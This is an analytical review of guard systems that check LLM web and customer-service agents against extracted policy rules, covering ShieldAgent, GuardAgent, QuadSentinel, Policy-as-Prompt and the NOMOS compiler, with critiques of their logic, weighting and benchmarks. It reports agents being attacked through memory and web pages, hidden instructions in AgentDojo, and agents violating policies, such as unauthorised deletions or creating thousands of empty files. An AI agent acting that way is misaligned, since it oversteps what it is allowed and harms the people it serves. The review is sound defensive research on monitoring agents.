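The model has to choose predicates that the guard can check from the agent's past observations and actions. It should also keep them general, for example `create_project` rather than `click_create_project`, so that one rule covers every way of creating a project.

One of the worked examples in this prompt is wrong. It translates "only authorized users can access personal data" as:

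(`is_authorized` and `has_legitimate_need`) → `access_personal_data`

The arrow means "implies", so the formula is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. An authorised user with a legitimate need therefore violates the rule by not accessing the data, while an unauthorised user who accesses it does not violate the rule. The correct formula is `access_personal_data` → `is_authorized`. The example also adds a legitimate-need condition that isn't in the sentence.

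GPT-4o did not always copy this mistake, since the arrows in the published GitLab rules point the right way. But the standard prompt for writing rules includes the example, so GPT-4o may well have written some inverted rules elsewhere, like those in the early version of Yu and colleagues' compiler.

### Temporal logic, and how little of it the rules use

The formulas are supposed to be in linear temporal logic. Propositional logic combines predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic adds operators for a sequence of moments, such as the steps of an agent's task. "Always A" means that A holds at every step, "eventually A" that it holds at at least one step, and "next A" that it holds at the following step. "A until B" means that A holds at every step until B becomes true. Chen and colleagues use the version for finite sequences, because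 an agent's task ends.

Many service policies are about the order of events, so the extra operators could be useful. For example, an airline might require that the agent not change a booking until the customer has confirmed the change. A simple "until" formula would be too strict for this rule, because in the finite version the customer has to confirm at some point. A conversation in which the customer never confirms would violate the formula even if the agent changed nothing, so a correct formula would also have to allow conversations in which the agent never changes the booking.

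None of the published rules contains a temporal operator. Each rule either forbids an action under certain conditions or relates one condition to another. The guard checks the rules at each step, so they could be read as starting with an implicit "always", but they could have been written in propositional logic.

The guard can still take earlier events into account through its predicates. One tool searches the agent's history and another answers yes-or-no questions, both using a small vision-language model that Chen and colleagues trained for these tools. If the search finds a confirmation, a predicate such as `user_confirmed` becomes true. Checking the order of events then depends on how the model interprets the history, because the formula doesn't specify order.

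### Refinement and pruning

A first draft of a rule may misstate the policy or depend on a condition that no one could check. ShieldAgent therefore uses GPT-4o to alternate between two kinds of revision.

The first stage, verifiability refinement, works on one rule at a time. GPT-4o checks whether each predicate is verifiable, specific, accurate, necessary, unambiguous and limited to one fact, and can rewrite, split, rename or remove it. For example, "handles data responsibly" might become separate conditions about encryption and permission. Chen and colleagues write that this stage also corrects inaccurate formulas by going back to the original definitions, but their prompt focuses on the predicates and doesn't tell the model to reread the policy.

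The other stage, redundancy pruning, works on the whole rule set. It groups predicates with similar meanings, and GPT-4o merges those that describe the same thing, along with any rules that have become equivalent. Chen and colleagues warn that refinement can introduce contradictions as well as repetition, but the pruning prompt covers only repetition, so a contradiction could survive. Datla and colleagues designed their optional solver check for this problem.

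The process stops when a round changes nothing or when it reaches a set number of rounds. There is also a limit on the number of refinements, so the system can start with the rules that seem vaguest. To estimate how vague a rule is, it converts each predicate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the embedding is to those of other predicates. A predicate's vagueness is its average similarity to its k nearest neighbours of the same type:

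V(p) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

Here s₁ to s_k are the k highest similarity scores. A rule is as vague as its vaguest predicate:

V(r) = the highest V(p) among the predicates in r

If k is 3 and a predicate's highest similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its vagueness is 0.8. If the rule's other predicate has a vagueness of 0.5, the rule's vagueness is still 0.8.

The formula measures how closely other predicates resemble a given predicate. Concrete predicates tend to be distinctive, which makes this plausible as a rough guide to vagueness, but there are likely exceptions. `delete_project`, `delete_issue` and `delete_comment` are all quite specific and would probably score high because they resemble one another, while a vague condition on a subject that no other rule mentions could score low. The score only determines the order in which GPT-4o processes the rules, so a bad estimate matters most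 when the budget runs out before GPT-4o has seen them all.

GPT-4o then classifies the rule as verifiable or not. A verifiable rule leaves the queue and returns only if a later merger changes it, so a mistaken approval will often remain. Chen and colleagues say that human experts may correct the final rules, but they do not report the number of corrections.

For the GitLab policy, Chen and colleagues plot the number of rules and predicates after each stage, and the vagueness of the rule set over successive rounds. These measurements can show whether the process stabilizes, but not whether pruning has removed a real duty along with the duplicates, because removing either makes the rule set smaller. The benchmark they built for ShieldAgent lists 1,080 rules across six web environments, but this count also doesn't measure the rules' accuracy.

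The plotted vagueness scores are GPT-4o's ratings, not results from the embedding formula. GPT-4o also wrote and revised the rules, so it may have missed the same problems each time. Human ratings of even a small sample would have been more convincing. The scores also don't measure how much of a policy a rule covers, since a rule can be concrete and still leave out most of its policy.

### Three published rules

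The GitLab deletion rule above illustrates this. The policy prohibits accessing, modifying, deleting and disseminating confidential information without authorisation, but the formula covers only deletion. Other rules may cover the remaining three actions, since the prompt encourages GPT-4o to split policies, but Chen and colleagues show only the deletion rule.

The rule also declares a predicate called `user_authorized`, while its formula uses `is_authorized_user`. This may be a mistake in the figure. If the working rule had the same mismatch, the guard would have no value for `is_authorized_user`. Software that treated the missing value as false would block every deletion of confidential data, including deletions by authorised users. A static check that every name in a formula has been declared would catch the error.

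The predicate's meaning is also unclear. Its description, "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", could mean that the user has permission or that the user has given consent. The policy is about permission, but elsewhere in the paper Chen and colleagues use the very similar predicate `is_user_authorized` for consent to a deletion. If an employee without clearance asks an agent to delete a confidential file, the employee has consented but has no permission, so a guard that checked for consent would let the deletion through.

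The definition field is also flawed because it defines confidential information as "Unauthorized access, modification, or dissemination of protected data". This describes a breach, so it doesn't help a model decide whether a particular file is confidential.

Another rule comes from a policy against creating, sharing or helping to distribute illegal content. Its formula is `is_illegal_content` → not `create_content`, which leaves out sharing and distribution. The rule is also broader than the policy in one respect, because the description of `is_illegal_content` includes content that is harmful but not illegal.

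The remaining example prohibits an agent from sending users information that is inconsistent with its source. Chen and colleagues present it as a rule from the GitLab handbook, but its reference field contains `empirical_policy` instead of a handbook section. The name suggests that the researchers wrote the policy after seeing agents make this error. The rule may be a sensible addition to a guard, but it isn't evidence that the system can extract rules from a document. Anyone comparing the number of rules with the length of the handbook would need to exclude such rules.

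Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, researchers tend to publish their clearer examples, so I expect similar faults elsewhere in the rule set.

GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a stronger model might avoid several of these mistakes.

### Grouping rules by action

ShieldAgent sorts its rules into two types. An action rule, such as the deletion rule, specifies when an agent may or may not do something and must include at least one action predicate. A physical rule relates conditions to one another without mentioning an action. For example, GitLab classifies data containing private information as "red data", which gives the physical rule `is_private` → `is_red_data`. Chen and colleagues include physical rules because the guard sometimes gets a predicate wrong, and known relations between conditions might make its decision more robust.

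The system then assigns the rules to actions. It links two conditions if they appear in the same rule or have similar embeddings, and uses these links to group the conditions into clusters. If conditions from the same rule end up in different clusters, it merges those clusters. It then assigns each action every cluster of rules that contains at least one rule mentioning that action. Chen and colleagues call each action's group of weighted rules a rule circuit.

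When the agent proposes an action, the guard identifies the matching action predicate and retrieves its circuit. This may save less work than it seems to, because the merging step puts rules about deleting data and rules about buying products in the same cluster if both depend on whether the user is authorised. A common condition like this could join much of a handbook into one large circuit, and the guard would have to determine whether each condition in it is true.

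The binding also depends on identifying the action correctly. A web agent may delete data just by clicking a button, and the guard has to recognise that click as a deletion. If the guard chooses the wrong predicate, it may retrieve a circuit without the relevant prohibition.

### From weights to a verdict

To combine the rules, Chen and colleagues use a Markov logic network, a method that attaches a weight to each logical formula. In this method, a "world" is one complete assignment of true or false to the predicates. A world becomes more probable as it satisfies more rules, and rules with larger weights count for more:

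P(world) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two worlds differ only in that one breaks a rule with weight 2, the world that breaks the rule is e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable. A rule with infinite weight is a hard rule, because a world that breaks it has zero probability.

The guard fixes the conditions at the values it has found and compares two worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. It allows the action if:

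P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

The threshold ε is a number that the user chooses.

This example uses the GitLab deletion rule, with its mismatched name corrected and an invented weight of 2. The data are confidential and the user is not authorised. Deleting the data breaks the rule, so that world gets exp(0) = 1. Leaving the data alone satisfies it, so that world gets exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Normalising over the two worlds gives probabilities of 1/8.39 ≈ 0.119 for deleting the data and 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.881 for leaving them alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.762, so the guard refuses the deletion unless the threshold is very low.

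The table adds two more cases. All the weights are illustrations and do not come from the trained system.

| Case | P(action) | P(no action) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 2, deletion breaks the rule | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.762 |
| Weight 2, deletion is permitted | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Weight 0.1, deletion breaks the rule | 0.475 | 0.525 | −0.050 |

With a threshold of −0.1, the guard allows the deletion in the last row even though it breaks the rule. At that threshold, a prohibition needs a weight of about 0.2 to stop an action by itself. Weaker prohibitions can stop an action together. For example, an action that breaks three prohibitions with a weight of 0.1 each gets a difference of −0.149, so the guard refuses it.

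The middle row shows a problem with positive thresholds. Inaction always satisfies a prohibition on deleting, so a permitted deletion can only tie with inaction, at a difference of 0. If only prohibitions govern an action, a guard with any positive threshold will therefore always refuse it. Chen and colleagues recommend a higher threshold where safety is more critical, but raising it above zero could block a large amount of permitted work.

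A positive threshold does suit rules written like the faulty example in the extraction prompt, where the conditions imply the action. With a weight of 2 again, and assuming that authorised users also have a legitimate need, the two forms give these differences:

| Form of the rule | Authorised user | Unauthorised user |
|---|---|---|
| Not authorised → no access | 0 | −0.762 |
| Authorised, with a legitimate need → access | +0.762 | 0 |

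The prohibition in the top row works with a threshold of zero or slightly below, but the bottom row needs a threshold above zero, because otherwise the guard admits the unauthorised user. No single threshold works for both forms, so a rule set that mixed them could refuse permitted actions in one circuit and allow forbidden ones in another.

The figures also depend on which worlds Z sums over. Normalising over two worlds makes sense if the conditions are fixed, but Chen and colleagues describe Z only as a constant, and in a standard Markov logic network it covers all possible worlds. The deletion rule has three predicates and therefore eight worlds, so summing over all of them would shrink the difference from −0.762 to −0.121. Each additional unrelated predicate would halve the difference. The sign would stay the same, but a threshold of −0.1 would be much more lenient for actions with large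 circuits.

Physical rules contain no action, so they have the same truth value in both worlds. Normalising over the two worlds therefore cancels out their weights, and they have no effect on the verdict. They could help if the guard considered several possible values for uncertain conditions, but the published procedure assigns each condition one value before calculating the probabilities.

### Learning the weights

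Chen and colleagues start with random weights and adjust them using actions labelled safe or unsafe, which can come from real use or from simulation. For each example, the training procedure calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the guard's score was:

loss = max(0, −y × d)

Here d is P(action) − P(no action), and y is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

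If a safe action breaks a rule, d is negative and the loss is positive, so training lowers the rule's weight. The system can learn to discount a bad rule this way. But if an unsafe action breaks a rule with a positive weight, the loss is already zero, whether the weight is 5 or 0.01, so training doesn't make a good prohibition stronger.

Suppose ten training examples break one prohibition and no other rule, and that nine are unsafe and one is a legitimate exception. As long as the prohibition's weight is positive, only the exception produces a loss, so training pushes the weight towards zero. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of zero on all examples, but the resulting guard would allow every action at any threshold of zero or below.

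The usual form of this loss, max(0, 1 − y × d), includes a margin that rewards a clearer separation between safe and unsafe actions. With that margin, the nine unsafe examples would outweigh the exception and the weight would rise. The software may include the margin even though the printed equation omits it. If it doesn't, the weights are a poor measure of each rule's importance.

A margin would not help with rare violations. If no training example breaks a prohibition, the rule affects both worlds equally in every example and keeps its random starting weight. Agents may seldom break the most serious prohibitions, so the training data would need simulated violations of each one.

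### What soft rules gain and lose

The argument for soft weights is that errors accumulate when every rule is absolute. If a permitted action has to pass 50 hard rules, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would refuse it about 39% of the time. On the benchmark Chen and colleagues built, ShieldAgent refused far fewer safe actions than a baseline that refused an action if any rule was flagged. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

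Soft weights reduce false refusals only if the unreliable rules have low weights and the threshold is below zero. If the threshold is zero, ShieldAgent refuses any action that breaks a prohibition with a positive weight unless another rule favours the action, so the prohibitions behave much like hard rules.

The drawback is that another rule can outweigh a valid prohibition. For example, a rule with weight 2 might prohibit an unauthorised deletion, while a rule with weight 3 requires deletion when a customer asks for it. If both apply, the difference is +0.462, and the guard allows the deletion. Even if the policy document resolves this conflict explicitly, for instance by making the duty to delete subject to authorisation, the guard still follows the weights learned from the training examples.

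ShieldAgent checks each rule separately before it calculates the overall score, so with soft rules it can also report a violation and still allow the action. This would be hard to defend for a legal prohibition such as HIPAA's ban on using genetic information for insurance underwriting. Markov logic allows infinite weights, so an operator could avoid this by giving them to prohibitions that a person has checked and leaving the others soft.

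Weights can partly compensate for some faults in the published rules. If the mismatched name made the guard block authorised deletions, training on examples of authorised deletions would lower the rule's weight. But the faulty rule would stay in the set, and anyone counting rules would still count it as a rule for its clause. Correcting the name would be better, because a lower weight also weakens the rule against unauthorised deletions.

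The rule on illegal content has the same problem because it uses one weight for both illegal and merely harmful material. Training that made the guard more tolerant of harmful but legal posts would also make it more tolerant of illegal ones. Changing the weights cannot make up for the missing rules on sharing and distribution.

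## How many violations the extracted rules catch in guardrail benchmarks

A rule with a missing condition may still stop most of the actions that its policy forbids, so researchers also count how many violations a guard catches. ShieldAgent clearly outperformed three other guards on ShieldAgent-Bench, but Chen and colleagues built that benchmark's violations from policies that their own system had extracted. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the extracted rules match the source document, though they are reasonable evidence of how well a guard applies a set of rules.

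### What ShieldAgent-Bench contains

The benchmark starts from 960 instructions for a web agent, which Chen and colleagues adapted from two earlier collections by adding sensitive details such as access tokens. The tasks take place in six web environments: an online shop, a content management system, Reddit, GitLab, a map service and the customer-records program SuiteCRM.

For each instruction, the researchers recorded a safe run in which the agent followed every policy. They produced the unsafe runs by attacking the agent through its memory or the web pages it visited. Human annotators then reviewed every run's safety label and list of violated policies.

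The unsafe runs fall into seven risk categories: forbidden access, forbidden content, hallucination, departures from the user's instructions, operations that need permission, common errors such as endless loops, and actions with delayed consequences, such as repeated failed logins that lock an account. Company handbooks rarely prohibit endless loops, so some runs probably test rules that the researchers added.

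Chen and colleagues write that they collected 3,110 unsafe runs, but their distribution table divides the same total into 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe runs. The table is more plausible because calculating a false positive rate requires safe runs. Both versions conflict with their description of one safe and two unsafe runs per instruction, which would total 2,880 runs.

### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

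Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with three baselines. In the simplest, GPT-4o receives the whole policy and judges whether the run is safe. In the second, GPT-4o checks each rule in turn, and the run counts as unsafe if it finds a violation of any rule. The third is GuardAgent, instructed to find any policy violation. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack.

| Guard | Accuracy | False positive rate | Unsafe runs caught | Rule recall | GPT-4o calls per run | Seconds per run |
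|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 56% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 80% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 79% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 87% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent's accuracy was 90.4% for attacks through the agent's memory and 91.7% for attacks through web pages. The paper does not give the share of unsafe runs caught, but if half the runs are unsafe, it follows from the other figures:

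unsafe runs caught = 2 × accuracy − (1 − false positive rate)

ShieldAgent caught about 87% of unsafe runs (2 × 0.9105 − 0.952 ≈ 0.87), so about one in eight got past it. The rule-by-rule baseline caught 80%. About two thirds of ShieldAgent's accuracy advantage over that baseline comes from fewer false alarms.

High rule recall is harder to achieve than a correct verdict, because the guard has to name the rules that the agent broke. The single prompt caught more than half the unsafe runs but named less than a third of the violated rules, so many of its correct verdicts had incomplete or wrong reasons. ShieldAgent showed the opposite pattern on attacks through web pages, naming 92.7% of the violated rules but catching only about 87% of the unsafe runs. Its soft weights may explain part of this gap. The two measures also average over different things, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

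ShieldAgent outperforms earlier methods by 11.3% on average, according to the abstract. This matches its relative gain over the rule-by-rule baseline (91.05/81.8 ≈ 1.113). But GuardAgent has a higher average accuracy than that baseline, and ShieldAgent beats it by about 8 percentage points, or 9.6% in relative terms. The 10.2% gain given in the results section matches only the gain on attacks through the agent's memory.

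The claimed reductions of 64.7% in model calls and 58.2% in time are also relative to the rule-by-rule baseline, which uses the most calls and time of the three baselines. Compared with GuardAgent, ShieldAgent makes 27% fewer calls and takes 46% less time. It still takes about half a minute per run, five times as long as the single-prompt baseline.

If only one run in 100 were unsafe, as might happen in ordinary use, about 15% of the runs that ShieldAgent flagged would be real violations.

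Chen and colleagues also tested the guards on three existing benchmarks, for which they had to collect the policies and the safe and unsafe runs themselves.

| Benchmark | Single prompt | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench, business tasks on the web | 74.1% | 84.0% | 91.1% |
| VWA-Adv, attacks using text or images | 90.3% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| AgentHarm, malicious requests | 76.9% | 78.4% | 86.9% |

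The paper reports an average gain of 7.4%, while the project page, *Shielding Agents via Verifiable Safety Policy Reasoning*, reports 9.4%. The accuracies in the table show a gain of 6.6 percentage points over GuardAgent, or a relative gain of 7.8%.

Chen and colleagues write in the caption to the detailed AgentHarm results that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed (by ±0.1 in an alternating pattern)", without giving a reason. These changes nearly cancel out in an average over 11 categories and can't account for a lead of 8.5 points. But researchers should not alter measured results, and readers can't recover the original values.

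### Compliance while the agent is working

In another test, each guard checked a web agent's actions step by step and gave it feedback. Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent complied with the policies in the tasks it completed.

| Environment | No guard | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
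| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

The largest improvement was on GitLab, where the share of completed tasks with a policy violation fell from 77.2% to 49.3%, a relative reduction of about 36%. One might expect a much larger reduction from a guard that catches 87% of unsafe runs in recordings. The agent may have ignored some of the feedback, or its ordinary mistakes may be harder to detect than violations that researchers provoke on purpose.

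These figures also leave out tasks the agent failed to complete. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, 20 of them without a violation, so its compliance rate is 40%. With a strict guard, it completes only 20 tasks, 12 of them without a violation. Compliance rises to 60%, although the agent now completes fewer tasks without a violation. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which presents another guard for web agents, avoids this problem by reporting compliance, completion without violations and overall completion separately.

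### Violations built from the extracted policies

Chen and colleagues directed their attacks so that each unsafe run would violate at least one policy that their system had extracted. If GPT-4o failed to extract a clause from the handbook, the benchmark contains no violation aimed at that clause, so missing such violations can't lower ShieldAgent's score. Comparing ShieldAgent with the baselines can't reveal the omission either, because the baselines all received the same policy.

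If a handbook has 100 binding clauses and the system extracts 70 of them, a benchmark built from those 70 could still give a rule recall of 90.1%. But if real violations were spread evenly over all 100 clauses, the guard would detect only about 63% of the violations. With 40 extracted clauses, the benchmark score could be the same, but the guard would detect only 36% of real violations.

The benchmark may reveal some errors in turning policies into rules. The extracted policies mostly copy the handbook's wording, so an attack could target the part of a policy about sharing confidential data even if GPT-4o had written a rule only about deletion. ShieldAgent might then wrongly label the run safe. But Chen and colleagues calculate rule recall over the rules in their set, so a rule that GPT-4o never wrote can't count as missed.

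False refusals have the same problem. If GPT-4o omits an exception, the guard will block people who rely on it, but the measured false positive rate will rise only if the safe runs include such a case. Human review can correct a wrong label on a particular run, but a reviewer who works from the extracted list is unlikely to notice a clause or exception that is missing from it.

Chen and colleagues interpret the high rule recall as evidence that both rule extraction and checking are effective. The result supports the claim about checking but gives little support to the claim about extraction. The HIPAA trial by Datla and colleagues had a similar weakness.

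In a better test, the runs would be written by people who know the source document but have not seen the extracted rules. For each binding clause, they would write one run that violates it and a similar run that it permits, including cases that depend on exceptions. The guard would then lose points for clauses that the system missed or misread. This would take more work, but a random sample of clauses would be enough for a rough estimate.

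Some recent studies use parts of this design. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 698 scenarios to generate training data for a guard and held out another 254 for human-reviewed test sets. It also executed the tool calls and recorded the outcomes. Every violation uses a tool that the agent may use in other circumstances, so a guard can't succeed by learning only which tools are forbidden. The study trained a guard instead of extracting rules, so its results do not measure extraction, but a study of extracted rules could use the same kind of test.

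Researchers can also look for violations in ordinary runs, without attacking the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports new policy labels for customer-service runs on τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. GLM-4.7-Flash violated the policy at least once in 123 of 164 runs, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 151 of 163. Both are fairly small models, and stronger ones may break the policy less often. Still, weaker agents produce many violations that nobody designed around a guard's rules. The hand-written reference rules of Yu and colleagues are another independent standard.

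Even with independent violations, a benchmark could still contain superficial features that reveal the answer. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes benchmarks with this weakness. In one of them, command length alone ranked a random unsafe example above a random safe one about 91% of the time. In another test, a simple lookup of tool names had an F1 of 0.901, which dropped to 0.495 on subject areas it had not covered.

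The audit did not include ShieldAgent-Bench, but a similar shortcut is possible there. All the unsafe runs come from attacked agents, so a guard might flag them by detecting signs of an attack, without identifying which policy the agent broke. Rule recall is less vulnerable to this because the guard has to identify the right rule.

### Three other guards and their tests

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also tested its own system, giving it short lists of requirements and having it write code to check them. *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compiles a policy book into predicates and logical rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) turns software design documents into instructions for a model that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. Only Kholkar and Ahuja measured extraction directly.

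| | GuardAgent | QuadSentinel | Policy-as-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A hand-written request listing permissions or rules | A policy book, such as Reddit's user rules | Design documents and prompts from two company applications |
| Output | A plan and checking code | Predicates and logical rules | A prompt with rules and examples |
| Test | 316 hospital-data requests; 200 web tasks | ST-WebAgentBench; AgentHarm | 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application |
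| Accuracy with GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 98.7%; 90.0% | 93.6%; 91.5% | 68–73% |
| Direct measure of extraction | None | None | Recall of 53.3% and 19.4% with the best model |

In the hospital test, a doctor, nurse or administrator asks a question, and GuardAgent must refuse if the answer requires data that the person is not allowed to see. It refused 158 of 162 forbidden requests and allowed all 154 permitted ones. GPT-4 without the checking code refused all 162 forbidden requests, but it also refused 8 permitted ones and correctly identified the forbidden data in only 67.9% of cases, compared with 97.5% when the code was used.

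The web test has six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence. GuardAgent with GPT-4 missed 20 of 100 violations. It had particular trouble with a rule that only users in certain countries may search for films, music and videos. Xiang and colleagues think GuardAgent failed to connect this rule to the requests because the rule was broad and the requests were detailed. A guard applying a whole company handbook would have this problem much more often. On ShieldAgent-Bench, GuardAgent's rule recall was 63%.

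Xiang and colleagues also claim that GuardAgent never interferes with permitted tasks, which holds for GPT-4 but not for every model they tried. With Llama 3.1, the precision and recall reported for the web test imply that GuardAgent refused 14 of 100 permitted tasks, yet the same table lists a perfect score on them. Their results still offer a good reason to use a separate guard, because the GPT-4 agent answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly when they put the hospital's access rules in its own prompt.

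These tests measure how well GuardAgent applies rules that a person has already written. GuardAgent also had worked examples and ready-made checking functions. Without them, its accuracy on the hospital test fell to 90.8%.

QuadSentinel comes closer to the full process because GPT-4o first translates the policy text into rules. For example, a ban on publishing sensitive information becomes `NOT (sensitive_info AND publish_content)`. While the agents work, one model updates the predicates, a logical check tests for violated rules, and another model decides whether to block the action. If that model decides to block it, a stronger model reviews the decision.

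The percentages reported for AgentHarm match counts out of 88 harmful and 88 harmless tasks. QuadSentinel stopped 75 of the harmful tasks and blocked 2 of the harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues removed the second review, it stopped all 88 harmful tasks but also blocked 30 harmless ones. The final accuracy therefore depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgement. In some of those 30 cases, the second review may have been correcting for badly translated rules, but the published scores don't distinguish these cases from other errors.

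AgentHarm is also a limited test of policy rules because many of its tasks are obviously harmful. An agent with the policy in its prompt and no separate guard avoided 82.4% of the harmful tasks, compared with 85.2% for QuadSentinel. Yang and colleagues count the agent's own refusals as successful blocks, so some of QuadSentinel's successes may not come from its rules. QuadSentinel helped more on ST-WebAgentBench, where it raised accuracy from 77.9% with the prompt alone to 93.6%.

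The comparison with ShieldAgent is less reliable. ShieldAgent's accuracy and false positive rates in this study are identical to those Chen and colleagues published, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them. The two teams used different sets of tasks, and on AgentHarm they used different agents. A lead of 2.5 points on ST-WebAgentBench could easily come from those differences. *StepGuard* (2026) includes a baseline called ShieldAgent-THU, but this is a different system, so it doesn't provide an independent replication.

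Yang and colleagues say that QuadSentinel improves "rule recall", but they measure the share of unsafe cases it blocks, not the share of violated rules it names. They acknowledge that the guard depends on an accurate translation of the policy, and they recommend optional expert review. In one of their examples, the guard lets an agent create thousands of empty files because the policy book has no rule against exhausting resources. The guard would also allow this if the book did contain such a rule but GPT-4o had missed it.

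Policy-as-Prompt gives some idea of how often a model misses clauses. Kholkar and Ahuja had a model extract rules word for word from the documents of a human resources application and a security operations application. The model sorted each rule into one of four groups: inputs to accept, inputs to reject, correct outputs and forbidden outputs. The researchers then compared the result with rules that security engineers had written.

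| Model | HR: recall | HR: precision | Security: recall | Security: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 53.3% | 68.6% | 19.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.8% | 42.1% | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 405B | 8.9% | 40.0% | 5.6% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 40.0% | 2.8% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with gold sets of 45 HR rules and 36 security rules. If those sizes are right, o1 found 24 of the HR rules and 7 of the security rules, while Claude found only one security rule. When o1 found a rule, it usually copied the text exactly, so missing rules was a much bigger problem than misquoting them.

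The omissions also affected the rules that a guard needs most. The o1 model scored zero on inputs to reject in both applications and on forbidden outputs in the security application.

These results may understate what current models can do. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and Kholkar and Ahuja spent more effort on prompts for OpenAI's GPT models than for the others. They also instructed the model to omit any rule that did not clearly fit one of the four groups, which probably lowered recall. The design documents of two applications may also be harder or easier to read than a regulation. Even so, with recall of 53% and 19%, a benchmark built only from extracted rules could miss many violations.

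With GPT-4o, the finished prompts classified 68–73% of test inputs and outputs correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence, but they do not report how many errors were missed violations and how many were false refusals. The 27 errors in 100 HR inputs could be attacks the guard let through, legitimate employee questions it refused, or a mix of both.

Security engineers reviewed the prompts and approved them after minimal changes. If the prompts had gaps like those in the extraction test, the engineers didn't fill many of them, perhaps because it is much easier to judge the rules on the page than to notice missing ones.

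## Static checks for extracted rules that cannot work as written

A reviewer can also approve a rule that reads well but could never work, such as the shop rule that blocked the tools needed to authenticate a customer. A program can find this fault by comparing the rule with the list of tools, without a gold set or a test conversation. Programmers call this a static check because it happens before anything runs.

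Yu and colleagues designed their compiler, NOMOS, around such checks. Their October 2026 preprint, from the company Corners, gives counts for each kind of structural fault, which they believe are the first published. Corners has released the rules, compilation reports and analysis scripts, but not the compiler or its extraction prompt. Outsiders can therefore check the counts but can't repeat the extraction.

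### Four passes, one with a language model

The compiler goes through a policy document in four passes:

1. Parse: a program splits the document into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model proposes rules for the clauses.
3. Resolve: a program compares each proposed rule with the tool definitions and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Materialise: a program writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, plus a report of every repair and rejection.

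The extraction pass uses Gemma 4 26B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines. The model picks a condition from the prepared list and names the tools, and the compiler uses the condition to classify the rule as a prohibition or a precondition.

This also works for clauses that grant permission. Under the airline policy, a customer can cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. The model chooses the condition that none of these grounds applies, and the resulting rule blocks `cancel_reservation` when that condition is true.

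Yu and colleagues report that the list eliminated the inverted rules, which had appeared in one domain, but they don't give a count for either version of the compiler.

A rule stays attached to a tool only if most of the five extraction runs attached it to that tool. This vote removes occasional mistakes, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

### The authentication deadlock

The model proposed the shop's authentication rule in this form:

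```
block when:   user_has_not_been_authenticated
tools:        all
```

The guard would refuse `find_user_id_by_name_zip` as well as `find_user_id_by_email`, and no other tool can make the predicate false.

The compiler finds this fault with a table that lists, for each predicate, the tools that can clear it, which means changing its value so that the rule stops blocking. It takes those tools out of the rule:

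tools the rule guards = tools the model proposed − tools that clear the predicate

The repaired rule still covers ten tools, including order lookups and every change to an order or address. Four of the 53 proposed retail rules, which Yu and colleagues call "candidates", had this fault. It probably appeared in four of the five runs. If so, the vote alone would not have removed it.

### The other structural checks

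Confirmation rules can cover too many tools. The airline policy requires the customer's approval before any change to the booking database, but the model also attached this rule to eight tools that only look things up or do calculations. A customer who asked about a flight's status would have had to approve the lookup first. The compiler keeps confirmation rules only on tools that change data.

Another check compares the arguments a predicate reads with the arguments the tool accepts. The retail policy requires the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the call. The model attached this instruction to four tools, two of which change an order's address or payment method and take no list of items. The compiler removed the rule from those two and kept it for exchanges and item changes.

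A mismatched argument can make a guard too strict or too lax. In the guard for customer-service tasks, the rule would always block its tool. Yu and colleagues also built a version for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In that version, a prohibition has no effect if the argument is missing. One predicate reads an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool in two of the benchmark's four settings calls it `recipients`, so the rule had no effect there.

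In the office-work setting, mismatches like this made five of the six links between rules and tools inactive. A tool that always refuses will show up in the first test conversation, but an inactive rule can go unnoticed until somebody exploits the gap. The compiler repairs the mismatch by substituting a broader predicate that reads the right argument, which can make the rule stricter than the clause it came from.

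Some predicates can never change in a given domain. The model proposed an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked its tools forever. The compiler rejects such rules.

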